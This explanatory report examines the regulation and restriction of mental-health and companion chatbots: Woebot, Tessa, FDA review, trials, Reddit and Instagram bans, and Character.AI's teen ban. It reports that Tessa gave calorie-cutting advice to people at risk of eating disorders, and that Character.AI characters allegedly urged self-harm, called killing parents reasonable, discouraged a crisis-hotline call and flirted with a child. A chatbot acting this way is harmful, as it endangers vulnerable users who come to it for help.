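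The company offered versions of Woebot for adults, adolescents and maternal health. They carried a notice, which appears in DiMe Society's *Woebot Case Study*, that the FDA had not evaluated them. The adolescent version was meant to help teenagers "manage mood and anxiety symptoms," according to CEBC's *Woebot for Adolescents*, a listing in a directory of child welfare programs. "Manage" is close to "mitigate," one of the verbs used to define a medical device.

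The company sought FDA authorization for another product, WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the FDA gave WB001 a Breakthrough Device designation in 2021. The designation is for promising devices and does not permit a company to sell them. A new mother could chat with the maternal health version, which the FDA had not reviewed, but WB001 needed the agency's authorization because it claimed to treat her depression.

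In April 2025 the company told users by email that it would shut down the app on June 30. Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Meeting them had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Generative AI created another problem, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something that would avoid FDA regulation.

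That explanation is probably incomplete. The FDA did not order the closure, and the unreviewed versions of Woebot had needed no authorization to operate. Alma Mater's seminar summary, *Developing Conversational AI for Human Health*, adds a technical reason, saying that Darcy's team retired the rule-based system in favor of more powerful generative AI. The company may have concluded both that a scripted chatbot could no longer compete and that it could not afford to get a generative one through review.

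By higemma's estimate, about 1.5 million people had used Woebot. It is unclear how many still used it in 2025 or what they turned to afterward. Anyone who wanted another chatbot could use ChatGPT, which OpenAI had been able to offer without a clinical trial. In this case, the FDA's requirements seem to have most burdened a company that had tried to meet them.

### Tessa and the limits of a narrow scope

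Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, and its creators deliberately kept it narrow. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. She told NPR, in an interview carried by WCBU (2023), that her team wrote every response in advance because AI wasn't ready for these users. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, cited a randomized trial with 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*. The researchers studied the scripted version.

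WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) carries NPR's fullest account of what happened. Cass, a company that ran Tessa as a free service, upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Tessa could then compose replies that nobody on the research team had written. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

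NEDA decided to close its human helpline after more than 20 years. On March 31, 2023, Thompson emailed the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would begin to "pivot" to AI-assisted technology and offer Tessa as a fully automated resource. Fortune (2023) reported that NEDA officials cited growing numbers of calls, longer waits and the legal liability of relying largely on volunteers. Former workers, who had unionized, called the decision anti-union. In June, Thompson said that closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection.

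In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and the chatbot's list of ideas included "healthy eating habits." When she asked for details, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It suggested that another tester measure body fat with skinfold calipers. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

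Much of this advice would be unremarkable in a weight-loss app, but it was dangerous because of who was likely to read it. A filter for generally harmful statements might have missed it. Tessa's narrow purpose determined who used the chatbot, but its answers were no longer limited to that purpose once the generative feature was in place.

The scripted replies may not have been safe either. In October 2022 NEDA passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organization. NEDA had learned from her screenshots that Tessa told her to find healthy snacks she liked and choose them over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips." Rauws said this text was part of the prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Either the script itself contained bad advice, as Rauws's account implies, or someone altered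 it after the researchers finished it, as Fitzsimmons-Craft's implies.

The results of the trial with 700 women did not apply to the upgraded software, because the women had used a different program with the same name. Tessa arguably met the FDA's definition of a device, which includes products intended to prevent disease, but NEDA, not the FDA, shut it down after public criticism. The failure also affected people who needed the helpline, which tens of thousands had contacted each year. NEDA could now offer them a screening tool and a map of other resources. Ostroff asked what would happen to these people, but nobody appears to have measured the outcome.

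### What the FDA's advisers wanted to see

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how the agency should judge generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion, so the committee would not consider the chatbots that most people use.

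It instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records broad agreement that such a device could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. The members also wanted safeguards. A clinician should first examine the patient for physical causes, such as substance use or a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. The app could have a single button for reaching emergency help, and it should make clear that it is not a human therapist.

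The FDA then loosened the scenario in stages, asking about selling the device without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and extending it to other conditions and to minors. The committee was more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression. Some members wanted proof that a device that works without a clinician performs as well as one with human involvement. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the committee hesitated to recommend the technology for higher-risk patients, including minors, without a clinician's oversight.

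The committee also questioned a common trial design, the waitlist control, in which half of the participants get the app and the others wait. People often feel better because they expect to or because something is paying attention to them, and a waitlist provides neither. The FDA usually wants the control group to use a sham app that looks similar and takes the same time but lacks the therapeutic content. A sham chatbot is hard to make because participants can tell whether they are having a real conversation. Pamela Scott, an FDA official, told the meeting that the agency was open to advice on the problem, according to the legal news service Law360.

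### Trials of two purpose-built generative apps

The Therabot trial comes closest to the committee's scenario, because it tested a generative chatbot on people with diagnosed anxiety, depression or eating disorders. The researchers trained Therabot on example conversations they had written to show good therapeutic practice. The Associated Press reported that after eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptoms than non-users and rated Therabot about as highly as a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose lab leads the research, called the results promising and said larger studies were needed.

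Those results have two important limits. The comparison group did not use the chatbot, so some of the benefit could come from attention and expectation. A person also monitored every exchange and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. The trial therefore did not test the chatbot without a human supervisor, which is how a company might sell it to a million people.

Flourish is a wellness app, and its trial focused on well-being rather than illness. Cachia and colleagues recruited 486 undergraduates at three US institutions in fall 2024 and randomly assigned them to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waitlist. Sunnie, an AI character in the app, talked with users about their mood and suggested activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Users opened the app about three and a half days a week on average.

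By the sixth week, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group, a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The app group also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and overall flourishing fell in the waitlist group but held steady in the app group. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings, which is perhaps unsurprising because they had not selected students for being unwell.

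Even the positive results are somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested at least 15 outcomes, and the eight that changed significantly over time had p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app did nothing.) With that many tests, one or two of the eight could easily be flukes. Some authors also had conflicts of interest. Two work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The authors who recruited students and collected the data declared no conflicts.

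Neither trial would satisfy the FDA's advisers, who wanted independent investigators, long follow-up and a stronger comparison group than a waitlist. Flourish doesn't need to meet those standards as long as its maker claims only that it improves well-being. Its results are modest but consistent with that claim, and few makers of wellness apps have tested their claims in a randomized trial.

### Can approval keep up with models that change?

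The FDA has authorized many more AI devices since the meeting, but still no generative one for mental health. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) found none among the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026. The digital treatments the FDA authorizes are narrow. In July 2026, it cleared Motivista, a prescription product for certain symptoms of schizophrenia that does not hold conversations. Moen concluded that the agency had done nothing public since the committee met, which is fair for mental health rules but overlooks a broader step.

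In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the agency asked the public 26 questions about how to grade risk, how to assess a system's competence before sale and how to monitor it afterward. The paper is not guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal authority to do everything the paper discusses. *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the ideas for monitoring after sale might need new legislation. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that comments closed on October 19 and that hundreds had come in.

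Approval before sale assumes that people will use the version of the product that was tested. Cass broke that assumption by adding a single feature to Tessa, and language models change far more often than Tessa did. The Flourish trial ran in fall 2024, and by the time its results appeared in 2026, AI companies had replaced most of the models from 2024. An app maker could keep using the tested model so that the evidence still applied, but users would be stuck with its known flaws, and the company that supplies the model might withdraw it anyway.

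The FDA already handles planned updates through predetermined change control plans. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device, so the maker doesn't need a new application for each planned update. For software that adapts, reviewers would look at how specific the plan is, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance and tell users about changes. This suits a company that controls its own updates better than one that builds its app on another company's model, since the app's maker cannot describe changes that its supplier hasn't announced.

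One idea in the discussion paper that could help is for developers of large models to give the FDA a file of technical information that app makers could rely on in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting the file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each app maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

Another approach is to keep the model from making the risky decision. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, which says it is the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan from the patient's doctor. Therapy can't be divided so neatly, because the conversation is the treatment. A fixed program could take over when a user mentions suicide, but the rest of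 the session would still depend on the model.

A workable system would probably separate two kinds of evidence. A long trial can show whether a type of treatment relieves depression, and makers could run shorter safety tests, such as simulated conversations with patients in crisis, each time the model changes. The safety tests would have caught Tessa's calorie targets if they had included a user with an eating disorder who asks about healthy eating. They couldn't show that patients still recover after an update, so the maker would also have to track real patients' symptoms, and regulators would need the power to act on the results.

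Such a system could work for a prescription chatbot with one stated purpose and a clinician who monitors the patient. It would also be expensive, and a company can still avoid the expense by claiming less for its product. Darcy's next product is meant to stay outside FDA regulation, and ChatGPT can already guide a user through the same CBT exercise without claiming to treat anything.

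## Bans on harmful communities at Instagram and Reddit, and where users went

Nobody appears to have measured where Woebot's and Tessa's users went. Users' movements are easier to study when a company acts against a public community, because researchers can count posts before and after and look for the same usernames on other sites. The best measurements are of Instagram, which blocked searches for hashtags that promote eating disorders, and Reddit, which has closed whole forums.

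Posting in a community requires other people, unlike asking a chatbot for advice. Someone who mocks strangers for their weight wants others to join in, so an empty forum on another site is no use until they arrive. A woman who asks whether to leave her boyfriend can get an answer from a different chatbot the same night.

A ban on a hate forum can succeed without changing its members, as long as fewer people see or suffer what they write. Bad advice from an AI, by contrast, mostly harms the person who asked for it, and moving to another service may not make that person any safer. Eating disorder communities fall between the two, since their members can harm both themselves and one another.

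### Blocked hashtags on Instagram

Communities that promote eating disorders began on websites and forums in the 1990s, before social media, according to *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study of content moderation and eating disorders. Many treated anorexia as a lifestyle rather than an illness, and members shared ways to eat less and pictures of very thin people. On Instagram, members found one another through hashtags such as #proana (short for "pro-anorexia").

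After an exposé in the Huffington Post, Instagram stopped returning results for some pro-eating-disorder hashtags and put warnings on others. Users responded by changing the spelling. For example, #proana became #proanaa, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). Blocking one spelling didn't block the others, so users could reach the substitute in the same app by typing one more letter.

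*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how these communities had reacted to the bans. Posts under the altered hashtags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders, according to a Georgia Tech news release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). The release's full headline adds that banning words makes the problem worse.

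That comparison alone doesn't show that the block made anyone worse. People who learned a new spelling were probably among the most committed members, and their posts may have been darker all along. Posts also don't show how often the block worked, with someone searching for #proana, finding nothing and giving up.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that the new spellings became more common and more distant from the original word. Newcomers who adopted the stranger spellings tended to stay active longer, and posts that used them received more likes, so spellings that began as a way around a filter seem to have become a sign of belonging.

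Some users later stopped using hashtags or other revealing text, which left moderators with only the images to judge. On TikTok, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found hashtags such as #edsheeran, a singer's name that starts with the abbreviation for "eating disorder". Of 138 uses of the misspelled #edrecocery, 69 appeared alongside #recovery, so posts that evade a filter can also reach people trying to get well.

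The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the hashtags searchable but linking to organizations that offer help on the results page, and offering recovery-related terms in the search box. TikTok blocks #ana but also redirects people who search for it to mental health resources.

### Reddit's 2015 bans

Reddit consists of forums that its users create and run. In 2015 the company closed several for harassment. These included r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to ridicule overweight people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied what the closed forums' members did next on Reddit.

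The researchers needed to separate the effect of the bans from everything else happening on the site. They matched each person who had posted at least five times in either forum with a similar user who had posted in related forums but not in the banned one. The two users in each pair had similar account ages, total posts and votes on their comments. The researchers then compared how each group changed after the ban.

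| Group | Number of users | Stopped posting | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 22,211 | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Matched users | 22,211 | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| Racist forum's members | 3,347 | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Matched users | 3,347 | 15.7% | 13.4% |

More members left than expected from the comparison, but most stayed. These figures count accounts rather than people, and a person can abandon one account and open another.

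To measure hate speech, Chandrasekharan and colleagues listed the words that most distinguished the banned forums from the rest of Reddit, then kept the 41 that people used mainly as hate speech. Before the bans, members used these words far more often than the matched users did. Afterward, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate members and 81% for the racist forum's members. With the longer, unfiltered lists, the gap shrank by 82% and 59%, respectively.

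Part of that drop would have happened even if members had not changed their behavior elsewhere, because the earlier figures include what they wrote inside the closed forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) make this criticism in *Can hate speech be banned online?* and avoid the problem by counting only comments in forums that remained open. They studied June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums at once without suspending their users. Affected users' slurs in the open forums fell by about 20%.

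The two studies cover different bans and use different word lists, but the 20% figure better indicates how much a ban changes what people write elsewhere. Most of the reduction remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared people commenting in the same discussion, so it did not come mainly from users moving to politer forums. The reduction took about 10 weeks to level off. The researchers think people may have brought habits from the banned forums into other conversations and gradually lost them. But a list of known slurs misses newly invented ones, just as Instagram's filter missed #proanaa.

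The hostility did not spread to the rest of Reddit in 2015 either. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found more than 1,000 forums where former members had at least doubled their posting, and the bans caused no significant rise in hate speech there. Users also created replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed some within weeks and the rest died out for lack of activity. Reddit could enforce its ban because it owned the site and could see every new forum. It had no such power over other sites, and the researchers acknowledged that Reddit had, in a sense, made these users "someone else's problem."

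### The members who moved to other sites

Many members of banned forums went to Voat, a lightly moderated near copy of Reddit that shut down in December 2020. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) estimated how many people moved there from r/fatpeoplehate and from r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in 2018. The table gives the shares calculated from their counts.

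| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate (70,739 users) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 29% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 15% | 29% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 16% | 22% |

These estimates are rough because Monti and colleagues assumed that the surge of newcomers to each matching Voat community came from the banned forum, and that people who kept the same username behaved like those who changed theirs. But the difference between the forums is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. Monti and colleagues suggest that mocking overweight people was a casual pastime for many r/fatpeoplehate members, while QAnon was part of its followers' identity. Of the QAnon followers they could trace who stayed on Reddit, 70% turned to its main forum for Donald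 Trump supporters. Only 6% of the traced r/fatpeoplehate members who stayed took part in a forum on a similar topic.

People who joined Voat generally posted less there than they had on Reddit, but the average share of their messages that were toxic rose from 28% to 36% among the QAnon followers and from 25% to 35% among the r/fatpeoplehate members. A few very active QAnon followers who had left Reddit altogether posted more than before and drove much of the new community's growth.

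Two other communities built their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, and r/Incels, for men who blame their looks and women for their lack of a partner. They compared the 120 days before and after Reddit shut each community out. Daily posts fell by 55% of the earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. Both also attracted fewer newcomers.

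The average person on the new sites posted more than the average person had on Reddit, but the bans don't seem to have energized the members who left. The researchers traced 8,651 The_Donald users and 286 Incels users who had kept their usernames. These people had been unusually active to begin with, and on average they posted less after the move. The most active quarter posted about a quarter as much as before.

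Among The_Donald users who could be compared before and after the move, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%, while Incels users showed no significant change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could not say whether a smaller but more hostile community does less harm overall.

A newer study shows that total activity can mislead. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) compared Voat communities in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Posts and comments in Voat's r/fatpeoplehate community rose from 180 to 46,750. The share that mentioned moving between the sites fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, although the number of such mentions must have risen from about seven to roughly 260. In the QAnon community, activity grew almost tenfold with no clear change in that share.

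Ahmed warns that these data don't show who moved, because users can't be matched across sites, and that Voat was only one possible destination. An automated keyword search found 13% of the posts about moving, and about 80% of the posts it flagged were about something else, so the estimates rest on one person's reading of 609 posts.

### What determines the outcome, and what carries over to chatbots

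More people move to a substitute when it is easy to find. Instagram's users only had to learn a new spelling. The_Donald's moderators set up their backup site well before Reddit shut them out, and advertised it at the top of the forum. After the 2020 bans, the most active members of left-wing forums commented about 15% more elsewhere on Reddit, while those of right-wing forums did not comment more. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suspect that the left-wing users had more alternatives on the site.

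This condition applies to chatbots almost unchanged, and it makes displacement more likely. A user who loses one app can switch to a general-purpose chatbot, as in Illinois. Getting around a restriction inside a chatbot may be nearly as easy. A language model can recognize a misspelled word, but a user can instead say that the question is for a friend or a novel.

Small obstacles can still discourage people who have not yet joined a community. Reddit sometimes "quarantines" a forum, which hides it from search and shows visitors a warning. Ahmed cites research showing that quarantines sharply reduced the number of new members but barely changed how existing ones behaved. A limit on companion chatbots might likewise keep out more newcomers than established users. Character.AI's age limit applied to both groups.

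Whether users move elsewhere also depends on whether they need one another or only the service. The copies of r/fatpeoplehate failed partly because Reddit closed them before enough people had gathered. A chatbot can give private advice without a crowd, so this obstacle to moving elsewhere is mostly missing. Chatbot users also don't join established groups whose members might object to bad behavior, and the presence of such groups may be one reason the hostility did not spread on Reddit.

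The effect of commitment probably carries over to chatbots. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about work resembles the r/fatpeoplehate members who accepted the ban and stayed on Reddit. A person with strong emotional reliance on one companion chatbot has more reason to look for a replacement, as the QAnon followers did. The comparison is loose, because the QAnon followers also wanted to find each other again, and a companion chatbot's user may want a particular character that no other company offers.

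The effect of a restriction also depends on whether the substitute is worse. Voat had fewer rules than Reddit, and the people who moved there became more hostile. Someone who leaves a carefully trained chatbot for a companion app with weaker safeguards could face more risk. Users can also benefit from moving if they leave an app with weak safeguards for a better-trained chatbot, or for a friend who knows both sides of a quarrel. A regulator that restricts one product therefore needs to know how the likely alternatives answer the same questions.

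It would be hard to find out which of these happened. Researchers had to guess from usernames even though Reddit and Voat posts were public, and private conversations don't have public usernames to compare. A rise in downloads of a rival app after a ban would be the same kind of evidence as the surge on Voat, but researchers would need a survey or records from both companies to find out who had moved. The download figures would not include people who stopped asking anyone.

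## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. About 10% of its 20 million users stood to lose access, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The ban restricts a group of users rather than a topic, so it works only if the company can tell minors from adults. It also ended conversations that some teenagers relied on for comfort, though they could start again elsewhere on their own, while members of a closed Reddit forum needed other people to join them.

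### From the first lawsuit to the cutoff

Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Users create a character by writing a name, a greeting and an optional description. A language model then plays that character for anyone who opens a chat. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,468 character descriptions and about 2,000 Reddit posts and found two prominent uses, romantic role-play and fantasy stories.

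Role-play differs from asking ChatGPT whether to leave a boyfriend, but it can turn into personal advice. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) points out that the teenager at the center of the first lawsuit against Character.AI had engaged in fantasy role-play that extended into deeply personal problems.

That teenager was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with the site's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October (Harrison Dupré, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, 2026). Other families later sued too. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that two Texas families alleged a chatbot had told a young user to self-harm and suggested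 that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

At first the company tried to make the conversations safer. On the day Garcia sued, it introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual dialogue, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also added parental controls, stricter filters, and a version of the chat for teenagers that restricted romantic and mature content.

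These measures had obvious gaps. Shortly after the lawsuit, Harrison Dupré's outlet, Futurism, found characters devoted to suicide, one of which tried to talk a tester out of contacting a crisis hotline. A year later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

Character.AI announced the ban on October 29, 2025, a day after two US senators proposed barring minors from AI companions. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating how chatbots from seven companies affected children. Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." This is a reason to limit access instead of improving the answers, since a filter that blocks sexual messages cannot easily prevent emotional reliance.

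The phase-out began by limiting chat to two hours a day, which the company planned to reduce to zero by November 25. Teenagers could still read their old chats, create characters, and make videos, stories and streams with them. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on these features than on chat, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

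The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. In the filing, it attributed part of its trouble to legal costs but described the business as unsustainable even without them (Koebler (2026), *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence of what the age limit cost. In December the company announced a buyer that would keep the platform running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, said the buyer was committed to the same safety standards. That commitment matters because the ban began as company policy, which an owner can change more easily than a law.

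### How the company estimates a user's age

The simplest form of age assurance is asking for a birth date, which a 15-year-old can get around by typing a different year. Character.AI added a model that estimates age from a person's behavior. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, the model considers the type of character the person chooses to chat with. It also uses other information from the site and from third parties. The company planned to apply the model to all new and existing users and treat flagged users as minors. An adult flagged by mistake can appeal to Persona, an outside verification company, for example by showing a government ID.

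Even an accurate model would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users are minors, and that the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults (both rates are invented). It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it flagged. The company could catch more minors by lowering the model's threshold for flagging users, but it would then have to ask more adults for identification.

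The company is also more likely to hear from adults who wrongly lose access than from minors who pass as adults, since those minors have good reason to keep quiet. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that the model has become more accurate, or only that it classifies fewer users as minors. Minors who pass as adults may be less protected than before the ban, because the adult version lacks the teenage version's restrictions.

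Figures on how many users were minors don't show how well the checks worked. Before the ban, fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, but self-reports miss minors who lie about their age. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official Discord server and found that half of the most engaged were aged 13 to 17. That group may be much younger than the typical Character.AI user, so the true share of minors could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

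A year after the cutoff, state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The count does not show how many minors were still chatting, because teenagers were allowed to keep their accounts and some accounts may have been idle for years. A proper test would have people of known age open accounts and use them normally for a few weeks, then count how many minors reached open-ended chat and how many adults lost access to it.

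Critics said on the day of the announcement that the plan lacked detail. Garcia called it "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, wanted to know how the company would protect users' privacy. She also objected that the ban left the product's design unchanged for adults, some of whom become dependent on it too. An age limit also doesn't protect adults from characters that pose as clinicians, the practice at issue in Pennsylvania's lawsuit.

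The privacy problem became more concrete when Character.AI, in bankruptcy, put its users' chats up for sale and 42 attorneys general objected that it had promised never to sell their data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Sending identity documents to Persona keeps them out of Character.AI's files. But using a model to estimate age from behavior gives a company another reason to analyze what its users do, including adults.

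Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media regulation, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But Character.AI had already tried parental controls and filters, and gaps remained. Its experience weakens the case for relying on safeguards alone, though it doesn't show that age checks work better.

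### Where the teenagers went

The evidence on where teenagers went after the cutoff is mostly anecdotal. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cited the analytics company Similarweb's figure of about 184 million website visits a month around the time of the ban. This could serve as a baseline, but it covers all ages and leaves out the app. A later drop would show that some people visited less often, but not how many were minors or what they did instead.

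Such a drop could also have other causes. Use by minors had already fallen noticeably after the earlier safety measures, according to Dataconomy. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* reported that users also revolted over advertisements, usage limits, intrusive guardrails and a smaller choice of models. Attributing the whole decline to the age limit would wrongly include any adults who left because of the advertisements.

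News reports described teenagers grieving the loss of their chatbots. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quoted a teenager on Reddit who "cried over it for days." Olga López, 13, said she was losing her memories with the bots. Another teenager used the app "for comfort when I can't talk to my friends or therapist," according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. This teenager had people to talk to but couldn't always reach them, so the ban may have left them without support at times like late at night. But these teenagers chose to post or speak to a reporter, and those who didn't mind the ban would be unlikely to appear in such stories.

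An earlier shutdown provides somewhat better evidence of displacement. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a kind of death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. These users had volunteered to write about the closure, so they were probably more attached than most, and their accounts can't be used to estimate what share of teenagers moved from Character.AI to other platforms. The accounts show that attached users will put effort into moving, as the most committed members of closed Reddit forums did.

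### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence on how users react in the first two weeks. It covers 30 cases from 19 platforms, between February 2023 and May 2026, in which a company changed or withdrew a chatbot that people were using as a companion. Half of the changes had a safety or legal reason, a category that includes copyright claims, app store rules and the protection of minors. Most of the others followed from commercial decisions, such as closing an unprofitable service.

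Nineteen of these disruptions had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to study. The researchers gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it. They used software trained on earlier Reddit posts to label each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They used a separate word list to measure the tone and intensity of language associated with grief.

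The researchers then used interrupted time-series analysis. They estimated each measure's trend before the change, using forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider shifts in mood. They then estimated how far the measure jumped from that trend on the day of the change and whether it rose or fell faster than the trend afterward.

The table shows the immediate change in the odds that a post contained each kind of expression, with 95% intervals in parentheses. A dash means the effect did not pass the researchers' statistical threshold. The last two columns compare disruptions with and without the feature.

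| Expression | Average disruption | Extra rise if the relationship was interrupted | Extra rise without transition support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% (0.3 to 20.6) | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% (0.2 to 11.9) | +12.3% (−1.3 to 28.0) | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% (−1.2 to 25.3) | +45.6% (10.2 to 90.9) | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% (2.7 to 77.4) | +49.2% (7.2 to 108.0) |
| Depression | – | +9.7% (−0.6 to 20.5) | +7.7% (−3.2 to 19.2) |

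An 11.5% rise in the odds of suicidal expression can sound larger than it is. If 2% of posts had contained it before a disruption, the rise would bring the share to about 2.2%. The interval for that result includes zero, so the data are compatible with no increase. Do and colleagues kept the result because their threshold limits how often they get the direction of an effect wrong, and does not require each interval to exclude zero.

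The second column of results concerns "relational discontinuity". A disruption scores high if it removes or sharply restricts something users need to continue the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to chat freely. A clumsy update that makes a character repetitive scores low, because the same companion and features remain. Of the characteristics studied, relational discontinuity was the most consistently associated with a larger immediate reaction. Anxiety, depression and stress then declined faster after high-scoring disruptions than after low-scoring ones, which suggests that some of the distress was short-lived.

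Transition support means concrete help with the change, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental health resources. An apology doesn't count. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases, and loneliness rose more in those cases. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, released software to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company closed. Both measures cost little compared with running the service, so a company that must withdraw a companion has little excuse for skipping them.

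By these definitions, Character.AI's age limit probably scores high on relational discontinuity, since it removed the conversations. The company gave almost four weeks' notice, shortened chat time in steps and left old chats readable. These steps may have softened the loss for some teenagers, though the study can't show by how much. Do and colleagues classed minors as a vulnerable group but found no reliable difference between disruptions that affected vulnerable groups and other disruptions. Only nine of the 30 disruptions directly affected vulnerable groups, which is too few to conclude that teenagers cope as well as anyone else.

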